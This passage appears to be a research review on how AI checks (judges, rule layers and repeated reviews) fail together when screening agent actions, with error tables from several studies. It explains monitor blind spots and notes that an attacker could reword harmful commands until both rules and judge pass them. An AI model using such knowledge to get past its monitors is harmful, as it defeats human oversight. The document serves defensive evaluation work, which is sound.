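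Under the Odds Law, enough copies of any check that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones can bring the error rate as low as the operator likes. The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically as the target error rate falls. Aksu states that this depends on each check adding new evidence, and that checks which re-read the same evidence add little. Aksu left open how far the benefit falls when errors are partly correlated.

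### Why each further check adds less

Han lets the probability that a check accepts a wrong answer, which corresponds to θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model, vary from one wrong answer to another. A wrong answer with an obvious arithmetic slip might have a θ of 0.05, and a fluent argument with a hidden gap might have a θ of 0.95. Every check accepts a given wrong answer with the same probability θ, independently of the other checks, so all k checks accept it with probability θ^k. The share of wrong answers that get past k checks is the average of θ^k, written J_k.

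The wrong answers that pass a check are mostly the convincing ones, and each further check increases their share of the wrong answers that remain. In the easy-and-hard example above, the first check misses 20% of harmful commands, the second misses 65% of those the first missed, and a third would miss 79% of those the first two missed.

Han's main numerical case starts with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Each check accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks' misses is 0.3. For the spread of θ, Han uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average and the correlation fix its two parameters at a = 0.7 and b = 1.63, and J_k is then a product of k fractions:

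J_k = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)

The table starts from 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. Successive checks accept fractions of 0.30, 0.51, 0.62, 0.69, 0.74 and so on of the wrong answers that reach them. The first check therefore catches 70% of the wrong answers it sees, the fifth 26% and the tenth only 14%.

| Checks | Wrong answers accepted, if independent | Wrong answers accepted, correlation 0.3 | Wrong share of accepted answers, if independent | Wrong share of accepted answers, correlation 0.3 |
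|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The two calculations agree for one check, so an operator who has measured only one check can't see the error that comes from extrapolating to more. The independence assumption understates the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 20 at five checks and about 3,000 at ten.

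If the checks are independent, J_k shrinks by the same factor with each added check. If they are correlated, J_k eventually shrinks only as k^(−b), and doubling the number of checks then cuts the remaining errors to about a third. Getting J_k below 0.1% takes 6 independent checks, but about 65 checks with a correlation of 0.3.

An operator can have reason to buy more checks when their errors are correlated. Suppose each check costs one unit and returning a wrong answer costs 1,000. If the checks are independent, the total cost is lowest with 6, because a seventh would catch almost no further errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the total cost is lowest with 15, because many errors remain and each check still catches a few. The operator then pays more than twice as much and still returns wrong answers 1% of the time, compared with 0.07% when the checks are independent.

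### The limit that blind spots set

In Han's main case the error rate keeps falling towards zero, though slowly. It can't do so if the checks have a blind spot, a kind of error that they practically never catch. Let s be the share of wrong answers that every check accepts every time. As k grows, the other wrong answers drop out and J_k approaches s. If c is the share of correct answers before any checks, and the checks accept all of those, the wrong share of accepted answers can't fall below:

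(1−c)·s / (c + (1−c)·s)

If half the answers are wrong and no check can catch a tenth of the wrong ones, at least 9.1% of the answers that pass every check will be wrong, however many checks are added. The checks can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/s, where s is the share of wrong answers that no check can catch, so the maximum here is 10. Two independent checks that each accept 30% of wrong answers would already multiply those odds by about 11.

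Whether such a limit exists cannot be inferred from the correlation between two checks. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture how programs fail together, and Han's main case illustrates the problem. It fixes the average acceptance rate of wrong answers at 30% and the correlation at 0.3, but many distributions of θ fit those two numbers. If 11% of wrong answers always pass and the rest pass 21% of the time, about 10% of the accepted answers are still wrong after ten checks. If 59% of wrong answers pass 51% of the time and the rest never pass, the figure is 0.07%. Han's beta distribution gives 1.8%, so the long-run result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

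Checks may have a blind spot because they share the answering model's misconceptions. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* points out that a capable model can also make errors too subtle for a weaker check to catch, even if the two share no bias. Using a check from a different model family may help with shared misconceptions, but not with errors that are too subtle for that check.

Checks may also lack the evidence they need. Aksu proves that checks that all use the same evidence can't together outperform the best possible decision based on that evidence. If the text of a deletion command doesn't show whether a folder holds the only backup, ten models reading the text won't detect this, but one program that lists the folder's contents might.

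### When more checks lower the share of correct answers

The examples so far assume that every check accepts all correct answers. Real checks reject some correct answers, and they reject some more often than others. For example, a check may repeatedly reject correct code because it is written in an unusual style. In the earlier two-verifier example, each check accepts 67% of correct answers on average. Han's second case extends that example to longer series of checks. The wrong answers are the same as in the main case, and some correct answers are much more likely to pass than others. These are the results for 10,000 answers, half of them correct.

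| Checks | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Correct share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,500 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 2,308 | 765 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 907 | 245 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 276 | 91 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 52 | 32 | 62.3% |

The number of wrong answers released falls with every check, as it must under the any-flag rule. But after the fifth check, correct answers are rejected at a higher rate than wrong ones. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct answers and 74.2% of the remaining wrong ones, so it slightly raises the share of released answers that are correct. The sixth accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, so it lowers that share.

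In a very deep stack, only answers that almost every check accepts remain, so the result depends on whether such answers make up a larger share of the correct answers or of the wrong ones. In this example, they make up a larger share of the wrong ones. Under the Odds Law, the result would improve steadily, because each check on average accepts correct answers 2.2 times as often as wrong ones, but when checks are correlated, that ratio guarantees only that the first check helps.

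Whether the falling share matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If the system blocks the output and stops, it releases fewer wrong answers with twenty checks than with five, but it also blocks nearly everything. Blocking that much may be acceptable when the output is a dangerous command.

If the system instead generates new answers until one passes, every task ends with a released answer, and the share of passing answers that are wrong becomes the error rate users see. Out of 1,000 tasks, users would receive about 310 wrong answers with one check, 213 with five and 377 with twenty. The average number of attempts per task would be about 2 with one check, 9 with five and 119 with twenty. These figures assume every new attempt is as likely to be correct as the first.

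Han's paper is inconsistent on this point. Han writes in the closing section that false alarms in a retry loop only add attempts and don't affect the share of correct answers. But Han's formula for that share includes the acceptance rate of correct answers, and the formula seems right. Each time the system rejects a correct answer, it makes another attempt, which may produce a wrong answer that passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also derives a law for the errors that get through and the cost of retries when verification is imperfect. Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested some of their theory on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but their held-out comparison of checking policies used a programmatic check rather than repeated fallible ones.

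An operator could avoid the build-up of false alarms by blocking an output only if most of the checks flag it. But this rule fails on outputs that more than half of the checks would miss, and adding more checks makes that failure more likely. In the easy-and-hard example, a majority of three checks misses about 18.5 of the 100 harmful commands, compared with about 10 when a flag from any of the three is enough to block. A majority of five misses about 18.9, and a majority of very many checks would miss all 20 hard commands.

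Eckhardt and Lee had found the same effect for programs that vote, including a case where seven versions did better than any larger number. *VStress* (2026) compares different kinds of dependence between simulated verdicts, averaging accuracy over the two classes of case. The majority of five verdicts was 11 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict when errors were independent, but about 1 point less accurate when errors were deliberately aligned.

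### Measuring the correlation and the limit

Han's method for estimating the correlation needs only two verdicts on each known error in a set. Suppose an operator collects 1,000 wrong answers from the system and runs the same check twice on each. If the check accepts 30% of the time, and accepts 153 of the answers on both runs, the estimated correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The known errors must come from the model that the check will review, because planted errors may be easier to catch.

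Finding the limit takes far more verdicts than estimating the correlation, because an answer that always passes looks much like one that nearly always does. Han simulated two sets of wrong answers. In the first, a tenth of the answers passed every check, and in the second, a tenth had a 97% chance of passing each check. The permanent error rate is 9.1% in the first set and zero in the second. With five verdicts per answer, the two sets looked almost identical, since an answer with a 97% chance of passing each check passes all five 86% of the time. It passes 50 checks only 22% of the time, and with that many verdicts per answer, Han's estimator could distinguish the two sets. For the 4,000 wrong answers in Han's simulations, 50 verdicts each makes 200,000, compared with 8,000 for estimating the correlation.

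The estimates from two verdicts were reasonably close in those simulations, at 0.27 for a true correlation of 0.30. Using eight verdicts per answer, Han's model predicted that 95.4% of answers would be correct after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the synthetic data had the kind of correlation that the theory describes, so these results show that the estimator works, not that real checks follow the curve. Han's paper, a single-author preprint dated July 2026, describes the measurement on real models as in progress. No results from that measurement appear to have come out by early October 2026.

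The closest evidence from real logs measures how often a judge repeats its own verdict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not fully covered the files it was supposed to review. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Given exactly the same input eight times, it returned the same verdict every time on 705 runs (91%). The test compared the verdicts only with one another, so it measured agreement rather than correlated error. But a judge this consistent would probably repeat most of its mistakes too, which suggests that asking it again with the same input adds very little.

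Han's model also treats all the checks as interchangeable. That fits repeated readings by one judge, and perhaps several judges with the same blind spots, but not a rule layer followed by a judge and a person. Such a stack needs a separate difficulty θ for each check, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. To learn how these difficulties vary together, an operator has to run all the checks on the same known errors, because repeated verdicts from one check give no information about the others.

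## Measurements of how often AI checks fail together

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately built systems fail independently by running them on the same cases with known answers. More recently, they have run similar tests on language models, mostly with exam questions and pairs of answers, and on a rule layer and judges with agent actions. If two systems failed independently, the rate at which both fail would be the product of their error rates. Two language models usually fail together far more often than that. In one study, a rule layer and a judge failed together at close to the rate expected from independent failures, though mainly on material that the rules covered well.

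### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1984, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other eighteen, with instructions not to discuss the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) explains that each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the entrance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new cases and compared each one's results with those of a well-tested reference program.

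The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times at these rates. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, so it would have been useless as a backup for the second on this fault. The phi coefficient for these failures is still only about 0.4, because the two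 failure rates differ so much.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA was a leading advocate of N-version programming, which means writing several versions of a program and letting them vote. He and former students argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual programming process. In its own study of six programs, the UCLA group found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

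In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs fail together when they are wrong on the same input, so identical faults are the wrong thing to count. In their experiment, the faults behind these shared failures often looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent.

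They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was among its researchers. Single programs failed on an average of 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%, so redundancy still cut failures about thirtyfold.

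Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures only for versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They did not claim to know how much failures would overlap elsewhere. The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

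### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly choose the same wrong option. They analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

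When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after adjusting for these similarities. On Helm, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher for a model one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 2 points higher for models from the same developer. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An operator who buys a second check from another vendor may therefore get one very similar to the first.

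Unlike phi, this measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. It is most relevant to a check that solves the problem itself and compares answers, because such a check passes a wrong answer when it reaches the same one.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, especially models from its own provider, because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct. It also marked more accurate models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A judge that works this way would therefore miss some errors and flag some correct answers.

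Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, not just the one they choose. They found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, which is a problem for any developer who uses one strong model to check another.

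### Panels of judges

A panel provides less independent evidence when its judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

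Kohli summarised the panel with a formula from survey statistics, which converts k correlated votes into a number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1) × average phi)

The average phi between two judges was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1 divided by the average phi, so adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

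All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. On 29 of those 51, the judges all gave the same wrong label, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an operator needs labelled data to know which judge is best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

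Some of the 51 errors are probably defensible readings, because Kohli drew a third of the sentence pairs from the ones people disagreed about most. But the panel also supplied only about 2.0 effective votes when Kohli asked it to choose the better of two answers, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At this accuracy and correlation, one judge repeats about 60% of another's errors. Together, the three supplied the equivalent of 1.41 independent votes.

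Using frontier judges from different providers made little difference to how correlated they were. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's three Gemini judges. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. Adding five of these small models to the study's six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

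But a low correlation doesn't make the small model a good second check. The judges had only two answers to choose from, so whenever two judges disagreed, one of them was wrong. The frontier judges were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the small models on about 34%. Together with the average correlations, these error rates imply roughly the following.

| Second judge | Disagrees with a frontier judge's errors | Disagrees with its correct choices |
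|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 57% | 33% |
| Frontier judge from another provider | 52% | 6% |

If a disagreement counts as a flag, the second frontier judge catches nearly as many errors as the small model and raises about a fifth as many false alarms. The small model's errors look independent mainly because it makes so many of its own. In majority votes on the same 400 pairs, the three frontier judges from different providers were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven judges. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the frontier judges were much less accurate, and the mixed group did best, at 71.3% correct.

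### What pairwise correlations leave out

For two checks, phi and the two miss rates determine the joint miss rate. For three or more, the phi for each pair and the individual miss rates aren't enough. Suppose three checks each miss 20 of 100 harmful commands, and each pair misses 4 of the same ones. Phi is then zero for every pair, and if all three checks were independent, 0.8 commands would get past them on average. But the three pairs may all miss the same 4 commands, in which case 4 get through, or each pair may miss a different 4, in which case none do.

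Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this. Voting or choosing among several models' answers can't produce a right answer when every model is wrong, so the share of questions they all get wrong limits how accurate the combination can be. For checks under the any-flag rule, the equivalent quantity is the joint miss rate.

Chen measured how often models fail together, using 67 models from 21 providers. Of the 330 mathematics problems that all the models attempted, 17 (5.2%) defeated every model. Chen compared this with the prediction of a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that gives each language model a hidden bell-curve score on each problem and counts an error when the score passes a threshold. Even with the correlation of every pair fitted separately, the copula predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of problems. The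 underestimate grew with the number of models, so the method is least reliable for long stacks of checks, where an operator would most want a forecast. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also uses a Gaussian copula, to choose which models to combine.

With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong entry in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed that problem, and a few wrong entries would change the result considerably. An operator can still avoid the forecasting problem by running all the checks on one labelled set and counting the harmful outputs that every check passes.

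*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that when errors are concentrated in a few members of a panel, the average correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse.

### One rule layer and four judges on agent actions

Yang's study is the closest to the layered review of agent actions described at the start of this report. It uses 1,119 actions, each labelled "block", "allow" or "warn". Yang measured misses on the 560 that should be blocked and false alarms on the 379 that should be allowed. The rule layer matched patterns in the action's text. The four judges were GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In 50 of 112 batches, the service answered with Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because many contained words that gave away the threat.

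The table shows misses among the 560 harmful actions, with a verdict of "review" counted as a catch.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
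| Rule layer and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rule layer and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

The last column is Yang's count of equivalent independent layers. It answers the question of how many independent checks, all with the same typical miss rate, would let through as many harmful actions as the real stack does. For two checks, the typical rate g is the geometric mean of their miss rates, √(m1·m2). If L independent checks each miss a share g, together they miss g^L. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate J gives:

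L = ln J / ln g

Haiku and Opus each have a miss rate of 10.5%, so the geometric mean of their miss rates, g, is 0.105. The rate at which both miss the same action, J, is 0.052. Together they are equivalent to ln J / ln g independent checks, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and J is 0.0125, which gives 2.06. This is just above 2 because the two missed slightly fewer actions together than they would if their misses were independent.

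A layer count is hard to interpret without its minimum, which it reaches when the more accurate check misses only actions that the other one also misses. The minimum is 1 if the two miss rates are equal, and it rises as the gap between them grows. Yang also tested a cruder rule engine with 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions. When it was paired with a judge, the lowest possible counts were 1.83 to 1.88, so the measured counts of 1.91 to 1.97 were close to the minimum even though they make the checks look almost independent.

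In Kohli's panel, the judges' typical error rate was 32%, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, so the formula gives about 2.6 layers for the nine judges. Yang's four judges count as 1.65 layers if "review" is counted as a miss. Adding the rule layer raises this to 2.77, but the true value could be from 2.1 to 3.8 because only two actions got past all five checks.

If a "review" verdict counts as a miss, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all missed the same 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge caught 13 of them, while adding the rule layer instead caught 28.

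Judges from other vendors added little. With "review" again counted as a miss, pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44, and pairs of Anthropic judges scored 1.22 to 1.32. This small gap is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings. Yang then ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, keeping full records. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, no better than most pairs from a single vendor.

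The pattern held across model versions, but the miss rates changed. When Yang reran the Anthropic judges with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6 also falsely flagged 76 acceptable actions, compared with 6 in an earlier run under different collection conditions. Pairs of judges still scored lower (1.20 to 1.37) than rule-and-judge pairs (1.88 to 2.18). An operator can probably rely on this general pattern but will have to measure the miss and false alarm rates in the system where the checks will run.

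### Unfamiliar commands

The rule layer looks weaker on actions that its developers had not prepared for. Yang leads the project that produced the rule layer, and all three sets of actions Yang tested came from that project. The first set was used to tune the rules. The project team wrote the second, and added rules whenever an action revealed a gap. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two sets. The third set covers cloud accounts, software build systems, databases and other areas outside the default rules, and the layer missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions (52.9%).

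A check that misses half of the harmful actions lets through about half of those the other check misses, even if the two are independent. In Yang's 12 comparisons, the rule layer with a judge was significantly better than two judges in all 12 on the second set, but in at most one on the third. The layer count doesn't show this drop, because it measures overlap relative to the checks' own miss rates. The rule-and-judge pairs still scored between 1.75 and 2.05 on the third set.

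Yang also tested the rule layer and the three judges on 558 risky shell commands from another research team. The rule layer missed 431 of them (77%), and the judges each missed between 60% and 73%. On these commands, the rule-and-judge pairs scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though still closer to independence than the pairs of judges. The near-independence in the main results may therefore depend partly on the rule layer and the judges both being fairly good at the material.

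### Counting "review" as a catch

The GPT-5.5 judge returned "review" on 47 harmful actions, and no other check did so on more than 17. The table lists the five conclusions that depended on how Yang counted "review" verdicts.

| Result | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
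| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 catches that the other three judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for pairs that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair is significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better every time, but much of that advantage disappears if nobody reads the deferred cases. When "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 appears to be by far the most accurate judge and the least correlated with the rest, so it would seem the obvious one to add. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so could not say which column is closer to real use. A developer should probably use the second column until there is evidence that people handle the deferred cases promptly and correctly.

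### Independence, difficulty and sample size

A phi near zero does not show that a rule layer and a judge are independent. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang set a test based on the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action that the rule layer also misses with its odds of missing one that the rule layer catches. An odds ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated. A pair counted as practically independent only if the whole 90% interval for its odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2.

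None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data fit anything from a useful tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed an easier test, phi below 0.30, but Yang rejected it as too weak because a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed.

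Larger samples would help, but the lower the joint miss rate an operator wants to demonstrate, the more harmful outputs the test needs. In Yang's first set of actions, no rule-and-judge pair had a joint miss among 129 harmful actions, but the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 harmful outputs with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

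It is also hard to tell why checks fail together. When two judges miss the same actions, replacing one with a different kind of check should help more if the cause is a weakness that language models share, but may not help much if those actions are hard for any check. Even independent models fail together more often on hard tasks, so *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) compares joint failures with those expected from each task's difficulty.

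Estimates of how much difficulty explains joint failures depend heavily on how researchers measure difficulty. Yang scored each action by how many of the other checks missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses between judges, depending on which checks went into the score and how Yang counted "review". Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, and on the main set of sentences it explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used the errors of small models, and adjusting for them left the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged on its main dataset. Frontier judges may find different items hard than people or small models do, so difficulty that these measures don't detect could still explain the rest.

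Yang tested whether judges share a weakness to disguised commands, such as encoded ones. At similar levels of difficulty, two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised command than an undisguised one, though the disguised group had at most three joint misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also found that seven defences against attempts to bypass a model's safety training did not fail independently, but it could not attribute the overlap to particular combinations of mechanisms.

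No attacker adapted to the checks in Yang's tests. Someone who knows the rules can write a harmful command that matches none of them, then reword it until the judge also passes it. Results for two layers on a fixed set of actions are therefore weak evidence of protection against a deliberate attack.

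## Experiments that set repeated AI review against a single pass

If a second check misses most of the errors the first one missed, it should catch few new ones. Several teams tested this in 2026 by comparing more and less review of the same material. Repeating a review usually caught a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. Some other designs did better, mostly those that gave the later stage new facts or a narrower question.

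### The same reviewer, once and twice

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 thirty items to review: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five errors that Song had planted. The model listed the errors it found instead of accepting or rejecting the whole item, and every review ran in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

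The single-pass version stopped after one review. In the other three, a second session also reviewed the item, and under the any-flag rule an error counted as found if either review reported it. The second reviewer saw only the item in one version, the item and follow-up questions written after the first review in another, and the item, the questions and another session's answers in the third.

Song compared the versions by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found, or one minus the miss rate. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. These are the averages per item.

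| Version | Planted errors found (of 5) | Miss rate | False findings | Repeat reports of a found error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.64 | 47% | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 41% | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 39% | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Second round from scratch | 3.10 | 38% | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

A single pass had the best F1 on 25 of the 30 items. In a pilot with ten items, one pass scored 0.366, two rounds scored 0.270, and three rounds scored 0.216.

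Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Song counts repeat reports of the same error against precision, although a developer could merge them. Excluding these repeats, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.41 for one pass and 0.35 to 0.37 for two rounds, so one pass still scores higher, but by less. A program also matched the findings to the planted errors by line number and wording, so a real error that nobody had planted would count as a false finding.

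F1 also obscures the trade-off between catching more errors and reporting more false findings. The first pass reports about two false findings for each error it catches, while the second round with questions and answers adds about nine for each new error. That isn't worthwhile for catching a slip in a presentation script, but it could be for a security hole in code. Song didn't test whether a single reviewer told to report its more doubtful findings would catch as many errors with fewer false findings.

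Song blames the false findings mainly on pressure to find something new once the easy errors are gone. On one item, the second round produced seven new findings. One was genuine, and the rest included style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. Reviewers who saw the questions and answers also started criticising the answers. Song told them not to, but in the pilot this cut false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

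Pressure can't be the whole explanation, though. The second reviewer that started from scratch had no information about an earlier round, yet it added 4.5 false findings per item, nearly as many as a first pass makes. Combining the two reviewers' lists is enough to produce that increase.

In the from-scratch version, the two reviews mostly missed the same errors. If each review misses about 47% of the errors and the misses are independent, about 22% of the errors should be missed by both. The actual figure was 38%, which corresponds to a phi of roughly 0.6, higher than the median of 0.43 for pairs of different judges in Yang's data. The second review caught only about 18% of the errors that the first had missed. These estimates are rough because Song ran this version once per item and the others three times.

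### Parallel reviews and fresh sessions

Song got the study's best result, an F1 of 0.393, by running three separate single-pass reviews in parallel and keeping only the findings that at least two of them reported. That is well above the 0.303 for two rounds with questions and answers, but only slightly above the 0.376 for one pass, and Song reports no test of the smaller difference. The method also takes three reviews instead of one. It probably helps because separate reviews tend to find the same real errors but report different false ones, so a majority vote removes more of the false ones.

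A fresh session seems to matter more than a further round. In an earlier experiment on the same items, Song compared a reviewer in a new session with one that reviewed in the session where the item was written. F1 was 0.286 in the new session and 0.246 in the old one, and a second review in the old session scored 0.217. (The scores are lower than in the later study because Song has since improved the matching program.)

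According to Song, *Self-correction bench* (Tsui, 2025) reported a related weakness in which language models failed to correct errors in their own outputs but corrected identical errors presented as outside input. Reviewing in a new session presents the model's own work as outside input. The first separate review already gets that benefit, so the finding gives no reason to expect much from a second.

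Repeated rounds have worked in other studies. Song cites MAgICoRe, a 2025 system in which a solver, a reviewer and a refiner work on an answer in a loop. It outperformed both taking the most common of several answers and having a model refine its own answer. MAgICoRe uses the review to rewrite the answer and is scored on the final version, so a false finding does harm only if it makes the answer worse. Debate between models has a weaker record. Song also cites a 2025 comparison of five debate methods on nine benchmarks, in which debate did not reliably beat a single model. The only change that consistently helped was mixing different models.

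### More actions in each review

A developer can also vary how much material each review covers. If an agent plans eight actions, a judge could read them one at a time or all together. Reading them together uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process), because every call to the judge includes the same fixed instructions. The measurements in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) work out to about 790 tokens per action for single-action review and about 220 for eight-action review.

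Han and colleagues tested how the cheaper option affects accuracy. They took correct plans for a retail service agent and for programs that operate several apps, and made pairs that differed only in the last action, which was right in one version and wrong in the other. A wrong action might, for example, exchange an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for. The software would have accepted every wrong action, so only the judge could stop it. Six judges then read the last action either alone or at the end of a sequence of two, three, five or eight planned actions.

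The table shows miss rates and false alarm rates on the retail plans for three of the judges.

| Judge | One action | Two actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% missed, 41.9% false alarms | 20.5%, 19.4% | 3.0%, 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5%, 9.7% | 0%, 29.0% | 0%, 100% |
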